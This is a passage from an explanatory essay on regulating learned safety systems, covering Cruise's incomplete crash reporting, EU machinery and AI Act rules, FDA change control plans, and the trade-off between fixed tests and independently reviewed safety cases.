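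Any reporting rule also depends on companies disclosing everything that matters. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the standing general order described the collision but left out the dragging.

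An engineer with only those reports would conclude that a human driver had caused the crash and that the robotaxi had little chance to avoid it. The engineer would then test how quickly the car brakes for a person thrown in front of it. But the dangerous fault was in what the car did after the impact, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to correct it. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case, it paid $500,000 and admitted filing a false report.

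The UN rules have the same weakness, because manufacturers write those reports too. Recorded data that an authority can inspect itself offer some protection, provided the recording continues after the first impact.

### Machinery, other AI systems and medical devices

The warehouse truck comes under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Machines with self-evolving safety software must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and the truck's detector stops learning before release. The truck's makers could argue that these requirements don't apply to them, although retraining from fleet data still changes the detector. An assessor would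 also have little guidance, because ISO/IEC TS 22440 is still a draft. The makers would have to tell the authorities if they found the truck presented a risk, but the regulation doesn't require periodic reports as the UN rules do.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must monitor them after release and report serious incidents. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The amendments agreed in May 2026 postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These duties never applied directly to cars, and the amendments also remove machinery from their direct scope, so the 15-day rule would not apply to the provider of a robotaxi or the truck.

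American rules for medical devices provide a way to change a learned model without restarting approval, which the other rules mostly lack. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the effect on risk. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. For the truck, such a plan could allow retraining with new postures if the new detector passes held-back scenarios and every earlier test, but exclude a higher speed limit. The plan sets the pass marks before anyone knows how the new version performs, which removes much of the temptation to accept a disappointing result.

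### Fixed tests or safety cases

The carmakers' alliance and Consumer Reports both criticize the standard of a competent and careful driver because the draft has no objective way to measure it, but they disagree about the remedy. The alliance supported the adoption of GTR 26 but wants measurable criteria based on scenarios and opposes regulation of companies' internal processes. US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a vehicle complies. But a review of procedures depends on the reviewer's judgment, and the draft doesn't define how much validation is enough, so different authorities might reach different verdicts on two equally safe cars.

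This is a strong argument, even though it comes from the companies the rules would constrain. A fixed test is also easy to explain to the public. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" that would check whether self-driving cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver.

The first argument against relying on such a test is that a short test reveals less about a learned system than about a human driver. A person who sees a standing pedestrian during a driving test will also recognize a kneeling one, but the truck's detector could find every standing worker and still miss the kneeling ones. If the regulator published a list of ten postures, makers would train on those ten, and the score would soon stop measuring how well the detector handles any others. One list also can't suit a robotaxi, a motorway lorry and a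 parking system equally well. In a safety case, the manufacturer has to state its assumptions for its own operating conditions, and fleet data can then prove them wrong.

But the manufacturer also chooses which assumptions to state and which evidence to include. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could function as "unreviewed self-attestations", and Cruise's reports are a reason to take that warning seriously.

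Confirmatory tests can meet part of this concern if the authority picks the scenarios and keeps them secret beforehand. They can't show that a system is safe enough. If the truck passes 100 randomly chosen dangerous encounters, this shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate in such encounters is below about 3%, a limit far above the target of one in 10,000. A failure is much more informative. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, as stated in the safety case, the chance of any failure in 100 encounters is about 1%, so a single collision would be good reason to reject the stated rate until the maker could explain the collision.

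The better arrangement is therefore a safety case with numerical claims, an independent reviewer, and a small set of tests that are necessary but not sufficient for approval. The UN rules have most of these parts, but they don't require numerical claims precise enough to be refuted. The work planned until 2028 could still add that requirement.

That work also has to deal with systems in which a single AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. In October 2026 Japan raised concerns about such systems because outsiders can't see how they reach decisions, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. A manufacturer of such a system can't argue for the safety of each link separately, as the truck's makers can for the six links from camera to brakes. Its safety case would have to rest mainly on test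 results and fleet data, and the choice of pass marks would matter even more.
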